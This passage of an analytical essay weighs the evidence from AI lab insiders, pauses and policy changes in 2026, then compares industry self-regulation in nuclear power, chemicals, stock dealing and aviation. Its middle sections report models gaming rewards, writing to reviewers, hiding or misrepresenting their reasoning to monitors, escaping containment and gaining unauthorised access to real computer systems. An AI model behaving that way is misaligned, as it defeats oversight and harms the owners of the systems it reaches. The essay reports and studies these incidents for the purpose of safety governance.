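People who explain why they resigned provide better evidence, though their reasons are often general. Steven Adler worked at OpenAI for four years, partly on safety research for product launches, and announced in January 2025 that he had left. He called the race to build artificial general intelligence a "very risky gamble" and wrote that no company had solved alignment. He thought a company that wanted to be responsible was stuck because its competitors could cut corners to catch up. He hoped companies would be candid about the regulations they needed.

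This is the same problem as in the five-company example, where waiting is worthwhile only if all five companies wait. Adler was criticising the situation more than any particular decision by OpenAI. His account could be entirely correct even if his former managers were making the best choices available to them.

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page letter and planned to study poetry. Sharma wrote of "interconnected crises" beyond AI and of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". The letter is evidence that a safety researcher at the company with the strongest reputation for caution felt such pressure. It contains no example of a test that Anthropic skipped or a model it should have held back, so outsiders have little to check.

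In the same week Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI research scientist, resigned because the company had begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig argued in The New York Times that this would give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules". OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig's warning concerns privacy and manipulation more than catastrophic accidents, but it has the advantage that later events can prove it right or wrong.

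### Warnings from people still inside

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI development. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, they included senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders also signed, and the company then called for the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible.

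The number of signatures makes it hard to dismiss the concern as that of a few discontented people. But signing was not a severe test of loyalty, because the letter asked for a means of slowing everybody down, and a loyal employee could sign it without asking their own employer to fall behind. A letter asking one company to stop while its rivals continued would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

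Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, when he announced his resignation in September with the words "Neither company is acting responsibly". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly. Coxon was not a safety researcher, so professional pride in safety work cannot explain his criticism.

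Two people still at Anthropic supported parts of this account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right that staff believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that concern rises with seniority. In his view, commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors stop companies from holding back.

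As Nolan reports them, these posts support what Coxon wrote about his colleagues' beliefs. In his, Marks also agrees with Coxon about the race. Neither post repeats Coxon's charge that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly. Hubinger's estimate is less unusual than it may sound. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

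Hubinger seems to have suffered no penalty, since news reports in late November still described him as the head of Anthropic's alignment work. This is good evidence that Anthropic's staff can speak frankly about danger. But his warning was close to the public position of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who published an essay calling on the industry to slow down soon after Hubinger's statement, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). A serving employee who wrote, in the week of a model's launch, that the model was unsafe would be a harder test of the company's tolerance.

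*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They described models that cheat to earn rewards in training, and that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

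OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model while it improved its security.

Mills's report draws on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news report, but it is not a survey. Mills does not say how many employees disagree, and the sources familiar with the debate may not all work on safety teams. The report is stronger evidence that there was a serious argument inside both companies than of which side most staff took. It also could not show what executives would do, because the feared decisions had not yet been made.

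Withholding a model from the public is also less of a sacrifice if the company keeps using it. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from an unreleased version of Claude. Some of Mills's sources imagine companies keeping their best models and selling only the products made with them, which could be very profitable.

### Delays, pauses and a withheld model

AI companies have themselves made several costly decisions for safety. In April 2026, according to Gizmodo, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's hacking abilities. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Anthropic therefore gave up sales of its most capable model while competing hard with OpenAI. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. The restriction was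 therefore temporary, and it brought the company a good deal of attention, but a company that cared only about that month's revenue would not have chosen it.

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed other decisions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February, while Mythos Preview was in reinforcement learning, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned one. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier copy of the model and changed the tasks that had taught it these habits.

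By spring Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its staff could check them. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded or punished the model for its written reasoning, which may teach a model to conceal what it is doing. In April the company stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use for problems such as being broken or easy to cheat on, and returned them to use only after repairs. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work.

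The same document reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about a task as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The reviewers may simply have made mistakes. But each dismissal also kept training on schedule, and loyalty could bias small, defensible judgements like these without anyone noticing.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, which prompted Anthropic to examine more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems. Two of the affected companies did not know until Anthropic told them, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet, so its decision to report the cases is evidence of good faith. It also paused outside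 cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and stopped training on some higher-risk tasks for several weeks. The company used the time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

OpenAI halted some of its work several times in 2026. On 20 July it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks, after employees' use revealed failures its tests had missed. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI also stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and let each project resume only after a check.

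By then, outside experts were accusing OpenAI of ignoring its own limits. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the break-in did not reach "Critical", the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety framework, the company needed to explain how the threshold worked. On 7 August OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while staff gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. OpenAI described the cost of its new security standards as "great" but gave no figure.

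The slowdown was limited. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, ten days after this announcement, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. That may have been consistent with the new safeguards, but a pause followed by a more powerful model delays the danger without necessarily reducing it. The benefit to the public depends on how much the safeguards improved in the meantime.

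OpenAI paused some of its work again in September. On the 20th, a research model looking for information found a gap in the filtering that should have kept it off the internet, and used it to reach a public chatbot. An automated alarm went off within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. The company's emergency shutdown did not work, however, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI abandoned the training run and paused training, evaluation and the use of tools for its newest models until 1 October. It has since built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its November account of managing frontier risk. Customers could use ChatGPT throughout, so the company lost research time but not sales.

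On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by six weeks or more, which is longer than either of these. He had promised after the company's stock market listing that Anthropic would not speed up training and deployment until it had enough confidence in its models' safety. A delay this long so soon after a listing could well displease shareholders, so it tests Anthropic's commitment to safety more than the promise did.

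### Anthropic's revised safety framework

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities outpaced its safety controls. The third version, published in February 2026, removed that requirement. Firstpost wrote that the change weakened one of the company's "cornerstone" pledges.

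In the policy, Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The new version still provides for a delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals and the danger is serious. Anthropic also promises regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals.

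The argument is partly right, because if a company delays alone and its customers move to a more dangerous product, the delay may not help the public either. But the old promise was valuable because it did not depend on that calculation. It would have been hardest to keep when the company was under the most pressure to continue, which is also when outsiders can least rely on the company's estimate of what its rivals will do. Under the new version, the same people who want to train the model also judge whether Anthropic is ahead and whether the danger is serious enough.

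The old rule was also easier to check, because an outsider could ask whether the model's abilities had exceeded what the safeguards could handle and whether training had stopped. A Risk Report gives outsiders a detailed argument to criticise, but no fixed point at which the company must stop. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, addresses the danger of sabotage by making separate claims about how the company trains its models and what its alignment tests found. Readers can dispute any of those claims, but Anthropic may still decide to continue.

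Anthropic's public goals are even less binding, because the company can choose, revise and retire them, and so is unlikely to miss many. In April, it reported that it had finished an internal study of how its data retention rules could improve its safeguards. It promised that within six weeks it would either publish a new goal on the subject or announce that it would not. In early May, within the deadline, it announced that it would not publish one and that it had begun a major project based partly on the study. The company was open about what it had done, and the project may be more useful than another goal.

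The revision looks worse because Anthropic was training Mythos Preview in the same month, and two months later it judged that model too dangerous for general release. This does not prove that the company dropped the rule to keep training, since rewriting such a policy takes time and the old rule might not have required a pause. Critics have noted a similar coincidence in the timing of Anthropic's report of 4 June, which called on the major AI laboratories to slow or pause frontier development. A general slowdown would suit a company near the front of the field, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its stock market listing only days before.

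The removal of the rule and the call for a general pause both follow from the belief that a company achieves little by stopping alone but a lot if its rivals stop too. Someone who cared only about the public or only about Anthropic could hold that belief. The November delay is better evidence of motive than either document, because Anthropic announced it without waiting for its rivals to agree.

### What outsiders do not see

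Safety staff who resign in public are probably more worried than their colleagues, more willing to attract attention and better able to afford losing a job. This makes the number of public resignations a poor measure of how bad things are inside a company, though the warnings may still be right.

An invented example gives an idea of how poor. Suppose a careful company and a reckless one each have 100 safety staff. Ten people at the careful company think it is taking too much risk, and 50 people at the reckless company think the same. Each worried person has a 4 per cent chance of resigning publicly in a given year. The chance of at least one public resignation is then

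1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34 per cent at the careful company, and

1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 87 per cent at the reckless one.

If an observer first thinks a company is as likely to be reckless as not, one or more public resignations should raise the probability that it is reckless from 50 to about 72 per cent, which is evidence but far from proof. If the reckless company uses non-disparagement agreements that cut each worried person's chance of speaking out from 4 to 1 per cent, its chance of a public resignation falls to 39 per cent. A resignation should then raise the observer's estimate only from 50 to 54 per cent. A year without public resignations should therefore not reassure anyone when people cannot speak freely.

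It is a sign of a healthy culture when staff criticise their company and keep their jobs, but the people who feel safe enough to speak may be those the company most needs to keep. Hubinger, for example, leads a field in which few people have comparable experience. A junior employee might expect worse treatment, and may have noticed OpenAI's disputed dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026.

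Pauses after a public incident are hard to interpret for another reason. After a break-in that makes headlines, another accident would bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so the company would bear a larger share of the harm. An analyst loyal only to the company might then also advise a pause. The best evidence of public spirit would be delays that a company chose before it had these reasons to pause.

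| Decision in 2026 | Length | Had the public heard of a related incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards part of Mythos Preview's training (February) | 3 days | No |
| Anthropic freezes its training tasks (April) | About a month | No |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview (April) | About two months until a similar model's general release | No |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning (announced in August) | 2 weeks, with the largest run held for longer | Yes, the Hugging Face break-in |
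| OpenAI pauses its newest models (September) | 11 days | Yes, the same break-in |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | At least 6 weeks | Yes, the incidents of the summer |

Anthropic's first three decisions support the argument for relying on insiders more than OpenAI's pauses do, because Anthropic made them before the summer's incidents and its staff had found the problems themselves. But two of the three became public only on 31 August, when the company had a strong reason to show that it had been careful all along. If managers also refused staff requests for a delay that spring, Anthropic had no similar reason to publish those refusals.

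A safety researcher who persuades a manager in a private meeting to fix a model leaves no public trace, and neither does one who gives in. Companies may have made many good decisions that outsiders never heard about, so the resignations could give too dark a picture. Companies may also have ignored many warnings from people who then stayed and said nothing publicly.

### Records that would settle the question

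The companies already hold much of the missing evidence. OpenAI, for example, should know how often its executives have rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The most useful record would list every request for a delay, a further test or a restriction, with the expected cost and the final decision.

An average can hide how rarely a company follows safety advice when doing so is expensive. Suppose staff ask for 40 delays in two years, 20 of less than a week and 20 of more than a month. Executives agree to 19 of the short delays and 5 of the long ones. The company could truthfully say that it followed its safety staff's advice 60 per cent of the time, although it had refused three-quarters of the long delays.

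Several other records would help:

- Planned and actual release dates, with the reason for each change, would show whether safety work moved the schedule or the schedule cut short the safety work.
- Figures for the computing power that a company promised to safety teams and the amount they used would prevent another dispute like the one over Superalignment.
- Successive drafts of safety reports would reveal whether warnings became milder as a launch approached, and who had changed them.
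- Anonymous staff surveys, with the response rate, could establish how many people share the fears that Mills reports.
- Promotion and departure rates for employees who had raised objections, compared with those of similar colleagues, would be a better guide to retaliation than the experience of a few well-known people.

Even a complete list of requests would not show whether loyalty had already shaped an analyst's estimate of the risk. If safety staff have come to see risk as their managers do, they will ask for few delays and executives will grant nearly all of them, so the list would look excellent. To detect this, a company could give the same test results to qualified people who did not know which company had built the model or when it planned to release it, and ask them to estimate the danger. If the company's own staff consistently gave lower estimates, the difference would roughly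 measure how far loyalty, or something else they had in common, was affecting their judgement.

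## Whether industries that policed themselves protected the public

Industry bodies for AI are too new to have much of a record, but older industries have tried similar arrangements for decades. The owners of US nuclear plants inspect each other's reactors. Chemical companies signed a common code of conduct. An association of stock dealers policed the market where its own members traded, and Boeing employees certified Boeing's aircraft on the government's behalf. The people doing this work knew their industries far better than outsiders did, but they also stood to lose from a strict judgement.

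### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody, but other reactor owners realised that another one could close their own plants. They set up an inspection body, whose founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*).

The US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every company running a US reactor joined. INPO sends a team to each plant every year or two, including engineers on loan from other companies. The team watches the staff work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and grades the plant. The public does not see the grades, but INPO's president presents them at a yearly meeting of chief executives. An executive whose plant has done badly must then face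 colleagues whose own businesses depend on that plant improving.

A poor INPO grade can cost a company money as well as embarrass it. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. If a company still does nothing, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency, can shut the plant.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, judges this system a surprising success. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, and no US power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. Researchers also cannot compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* points out that nearly every company in a concentrated industry tends to join such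 a programme at the same time.

The Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, is the best-known example of INPO's influence. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding, according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The next year a government inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff regularly slept on duty. INPO then told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its recovery plan was inadequate and that its senior management was the problem. The chairman and the president both left in 1988, and the reactors restarted the following year.

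INPO saw the problem early and helped to remove the people responsible, which few industry bodies have done to a member. But the plant ran for another 27 months after the 1984 warning, while people living nearby knew nothing about it, and it took a government order to stop the reactors. INPO's strongest sanction was therefore its ability to call in the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO has twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

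That sanction is useless when nobody notices the danger. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the pressure. The leak had gone on for years, and neither INPO's visits nor the government's inspections had caught it.

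The NRC had also missed a chance to find the hole sooner. In late 2001 its staff wanted Davis-Besse to shut by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks, but they agreed to let it run until February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that they had agreed largely to spare the owner money. Some critics had long expected such trouble. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". POGO was arguing a case and chose quotations that supported it. Still, a regulator that trusts a good industry body may let its own inspections weaken, and the industry body then loses the threat that made it effective.

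### Chemicals

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Surveys found that most people did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

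Responsible Care has ten principles and originally had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work continually on reducing their waste, for example, but set no target. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody from outside checked it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox studied the programme about ten years after it began, the association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

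King and Lenox could test the programme because US law requires factories to report their toxic emissions every year. They used reports from 3,606 plants covering 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, a test that relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. So the safer conclusion is that they found no sign that membership helped. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half in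 those years, but non-members progressed faster after 1990.

A code without checks can make the worst companies harder to find. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because every member can point to the same principles and outsiders cannot tell who follows them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, separates the problem into three parts: poor performers join to improve their image, members promise more effort than they make, and companies outside benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

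Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care from the kind of company that joins it. Suppose strict local rules force a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey. Joining the programme then costs the company less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, and membership also covers its plant in Louisiana. The New Jersey rules give it no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the programme. An early version of this research found that membership did not reduce pollution, and in some calculations raised toxic air pollution relative to plant size by 7 to 9 per cent. The final version estimated that members' plants released 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year.

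The same two economists found that the programme made plants safer. On the raw figures, members had more accidents serious enough to kill someone or put three people in hospital, about 1.6 per 100 plants each year compared with 1.1 at other plants. But members also tended to be larger and to do more hazardous work. After allowing for such differences, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they matched each member's plant with a similar one outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents. The larger estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than usual, and they found no clear effect on fatal accidents. The benefit is therefore probably real, but its size is very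 uncertain.

A company can pollute more and still have fewer accidents because it has more to gain from preventing accidents. An explosion destroys its equipment, raises its insurance premiums and hurts its own workers. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) adds that safety can improve at low cost once senior managers focus on it, and Responsible Care made chief executives report on safety to their peers. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals concerned, so a company gained little by emitting less. In the delayed-release example's terms, the company's share of the harm, s, was high for accidents and low for pollution. Responsible Care seems to have helped companies do what was already in their interest.

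Responsible Care may also have changed what was in chemical companies' interest. Barnett and King measured how far these companies' share prices fell when a different company had an accident. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost others in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1 per cent, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion. After the programme began, the loss was negligible. Other companies were protected if the company that had the accident was a member, and non-members benefited as much as members did.

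In the five-company example, r was a company's share of the harm from a rival's accident, and these losses measure it directly. If an industry body reassures people so well that r falls to zero, each company in the example will accept a rule only if it costs the company $50 million or less, down from $90 million. So a body that improves its industry's image faster than its safety weakens its members' reason to police each other. Given the safety findings, investors may have had good reason to feel reassured about chemical accidents, but not about pollution.

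The industry responded to the early criticism by adding outside verification. By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with what it called a "modernized management system", along with a security programme that third parties would check, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed a certificate from an independent auditor. Critics had wanted this reform, but it seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

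Serious accidents are rare, so that second study could have missed a modest improvement. A likely reason for the lack of effect on pollution is that the auditors certified how a company managed its plants, not how much pollution it released. A company could therefore be certified for its procedures for setting targets even if the targets were easy.

### Stock dealers

On Nasdaq, a US stock market, dealers quote one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and they keep the difference. In the early 1990s they generally quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. If dealers used every eighth, competition could narrow the gap between the best buying and selling prices to 12.5 cents. If they used only the even eighths, which are quarters, the gap could never be less than 25 cents. At those minimum gaps, a customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250 instead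 of $125.

Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple. They tested ordinary explanations, such as trading volume, but none accounted for the pattern. Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, report that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began using odd eighths on 27 May, and the average gap between buying and selling prices fell by nearly half. It seems unlikely that an overnight drop in the dealers' costs caused the change.

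The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) should have noticed first. It owned Nasdaq, and federal law also made it responsible for policing the market and protecting investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised the NASD, opened an investigation in autumn 1994. Its staff questioned traders and listened to thousands of hours of recorded telephone calls.

In its 1996 report, the SEC concluded that dealers had treated the avoidance of odd eighths as an "ethic" or a "professional norm". Senior traders taught it to new ones. Dealers who broke it could expect angry telephone calls, and some colleagues would refuse to trade with them. One trader recalled complying when young because "I wanted to be accepted." Kwak described the same influence of relationships among financial regulators, but here it cost customers money every day. The dealers shared and enforced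 a standard of professional conduct that served only themselves.

The same dealers behaved differently where customers couldn't see them. On Instinet, a private trading system that hid dealers' identities, they used odd and even eighths about equally, and about 85 per cent of their quotes were better than the best public price on Nasdaq. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003), in *Market Maker Quotation Behavior and Pretrade Transparency*, also found in later data that dealers were more willing to narrow the gap when they could quote anonymously. Anonymity protected dealers from their colleagues' disapproval, but the SEC thought it mattered more that a better price on Instinet did not oblige any dealer to offer the public a better one.

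Some economists reject the charge of collusion. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* argues that the pattern follows from each stock's economic characteristics and from arrangements that send orders to a chosen dealer regardless of that dealer's quote. Benston (2020), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, objects that Christie and Schultz did not examine the gaps between prices. The US Justice Department found no sign that all the dealers had met and made an agreement, but its complaint, published in the Federal Register, still treated the convention as illegal price-fixing. These objections bear on how the convention arose, but they do less to explain the angry telephone calls, which would have been unnecessary if every dealer had independently preferred even eighths.

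The NASD knew about the convention years before the newspapers did. In June 1990, members of its trading committee discussed the practice and the calls to dealers who narrowed the gap. The committee decided that this was an internal matter for the traders' own trade association. In 1992, a senior NASD executive described the peer pressure in a memorandum to management and recommended protecting dealers who competed on price. The NASD did not investigate. When Christie and Schultz published their study, the NASD issued denials and paid for research to discredit them.

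The SEC traced this failure to how the association governed itself. Dealers filled the committees that wrote trading rules, decided whom to prosecute and judged the cases. The association pursued small firms whose trading methods the dealers disliked, but was lenient when dealers refused to honour their quoted prices. It brought only six formal cases of that kind against larger firms from 1991 to 1994, then 13 in 1995, once the SEC was watching. One executive congratulated staff on a disciplinary case by calling it good service to "our market maker customers".

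The SEC censured the association, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The association moved its regulatory work into a separate company, gave people from outside the industry a majority on its main board, and promised to spend an extra $100 million over five years on enforcement and surveillance. Professional hearing officers replaced dealers in presiding over disciplinary cases. The SEC, whose job for more than fifty years had been to oversee the association, also accepted some responsibility. It had acted only after two academics published the evidence.

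In 2007 the association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, and several plans for an AI standards body draw on it. FINRA bars hundreds of brokers from the industry in a typical year, whereas the chemical association had expelled nobody for breaking its codes. FINRA has had more trouble with repeat offenders. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined the records of US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of offenders lost their jobs afterwards, but many found work at another firm, often one that already employed other offenders.

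These figures include disputes that firms settled with customers as well as proven violations, and some of the advisers answered to other regulators. They still suggest that punishing individuals was not enough when certain firms were willing to hire them afterwards. Since 2022 FINRA has been able to require firms with far more misconduct than their peers to set aside money that they cannot withdraw without permission. That rule addresses the source of the problem by targeting the firms, but it took effect roughly 15 years after FINRA was created.

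### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft design in the United States. It does not have enough engineers to check everything, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work in its name. At Boeing, about 1,500 people had this authority, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The FAA used to appoint such engineers individually, but under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose and managed them itself. Like an AI company's safety team, these employees were paid by the company whose product they were judging, but they also had a formal duty to the government, which safety teams lack.

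The 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from one sensor at a time. When sensors failed, the software helped cause two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. Governments around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020.

A committee of the US House of Representatives published its investigation that September. It found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. Government guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing did not share this test result with the FAA. The committee also described several occasions on which employees with FAA authority knew something important and did not tell the agency.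 In some of these cases an employee raised the concern inside Boeing, but the company did not change the design enough and no one pursued it further.

Boeing had surveyed these employees about pressure in November 2016, two years before the first crash. Of those who replied, 39 per cent said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The survey could not show how often the pressure changed a decision, and people who felt strongly may have been more likely to reply. But Boeing had a clear warning that many of the people certifying its aircraft did not feel free to do so honestly, and the FAA did not have it.

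Boeing had strong financial reasons to avoid a disaster. The grounding cost it around $20 billion, and in 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. In the delayed-release example, a company makes the right choice if it bears enough of the harm. Boeing bore much of the harm and still chose badly, because its staff underestimated the danger while rushing to match a new Airbus aircraft. The threat of a heavy penalty cannot correct a decision when the people making it don't believe the accident will happen.

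In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and to give them a direct line to its own staff. Managers who interfere with these individuals' work now face fines. An expert panel set up under the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit to make retaliation harder, but that opportunities for it remained. The panel also found that employees did not always understand or trust the company's procedures for reporting safety concerns.

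A month before that report, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. The fault was in manufacturing, not design certification, so it does not prove that the reforms had failed. The FAA responded by limiting how many of the aircraft Boeing could build. It had been inspecting each new 737 MAX itself since 2019, and it let Boeing resume some of those final checks, in alternate weeks, only in September 2025. Few AI regulators have the legal power to withdraw a company's authority and return it in stages.

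### How AI companies compare

The four cases differ in how the industry punished its members, whether one company's failure hurt the rest, how easily outsiders could see a failure, and what the government could do.

| | Sanctions | Shared consequences | Visibility of failure | Public backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear power** | Peer pressure, insurance costs and referral to the regulator | Very strong | Low until a breakdown, because grades are secret | An agency that can shut a plant |
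| **Chemicals** | Almost none | Strong after Bhopal, then weak | High for accidents; emissions visible because the law requires reports | Environmental and workplace laws, but no role in enforcing the code |
| **Nasdaq dealers** | Strong, but used against dealers who lowered prices | Weak until the scandal | Low until academics studied the quotes | An agency with full powers that acted late |
| **Boeing** | Loss of delegated authority | Weak, since customers could turn to Airbus | Low during design, then very high | An agency that can ground an aircraft but relied on Boeing's staff |
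| **Frontier AI companies** | Almost none | Uncertain | Low inside the company | Partial, and different in each country |

In their use of sanctions, AI companies most resemble the chemical industry of the 1990s. Neither the Frontier Model Forum's founding plan nor September's Joint Commitment includes penalties. The commitment provides for an external auditor, but so did Responsible Care from 2005. AI auditors may achieve as little as the chemical auditors did if they confirm only that a company followed its own procedures. An auditor who tests the model and reports how it behaves would be checking what can hurt people.

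Insurance could provide another sanction, as it does for nuclear plants. US law requires a reactor's owner to carry accident insurance, which gives the insurer influence over how the owner runs it. A frontier AI company can generally train and sell a model without comparable insurance. If governments required it, insurers would have a reason to demand safety grades and charge careless companies more, provided they could estimate the risk at all.

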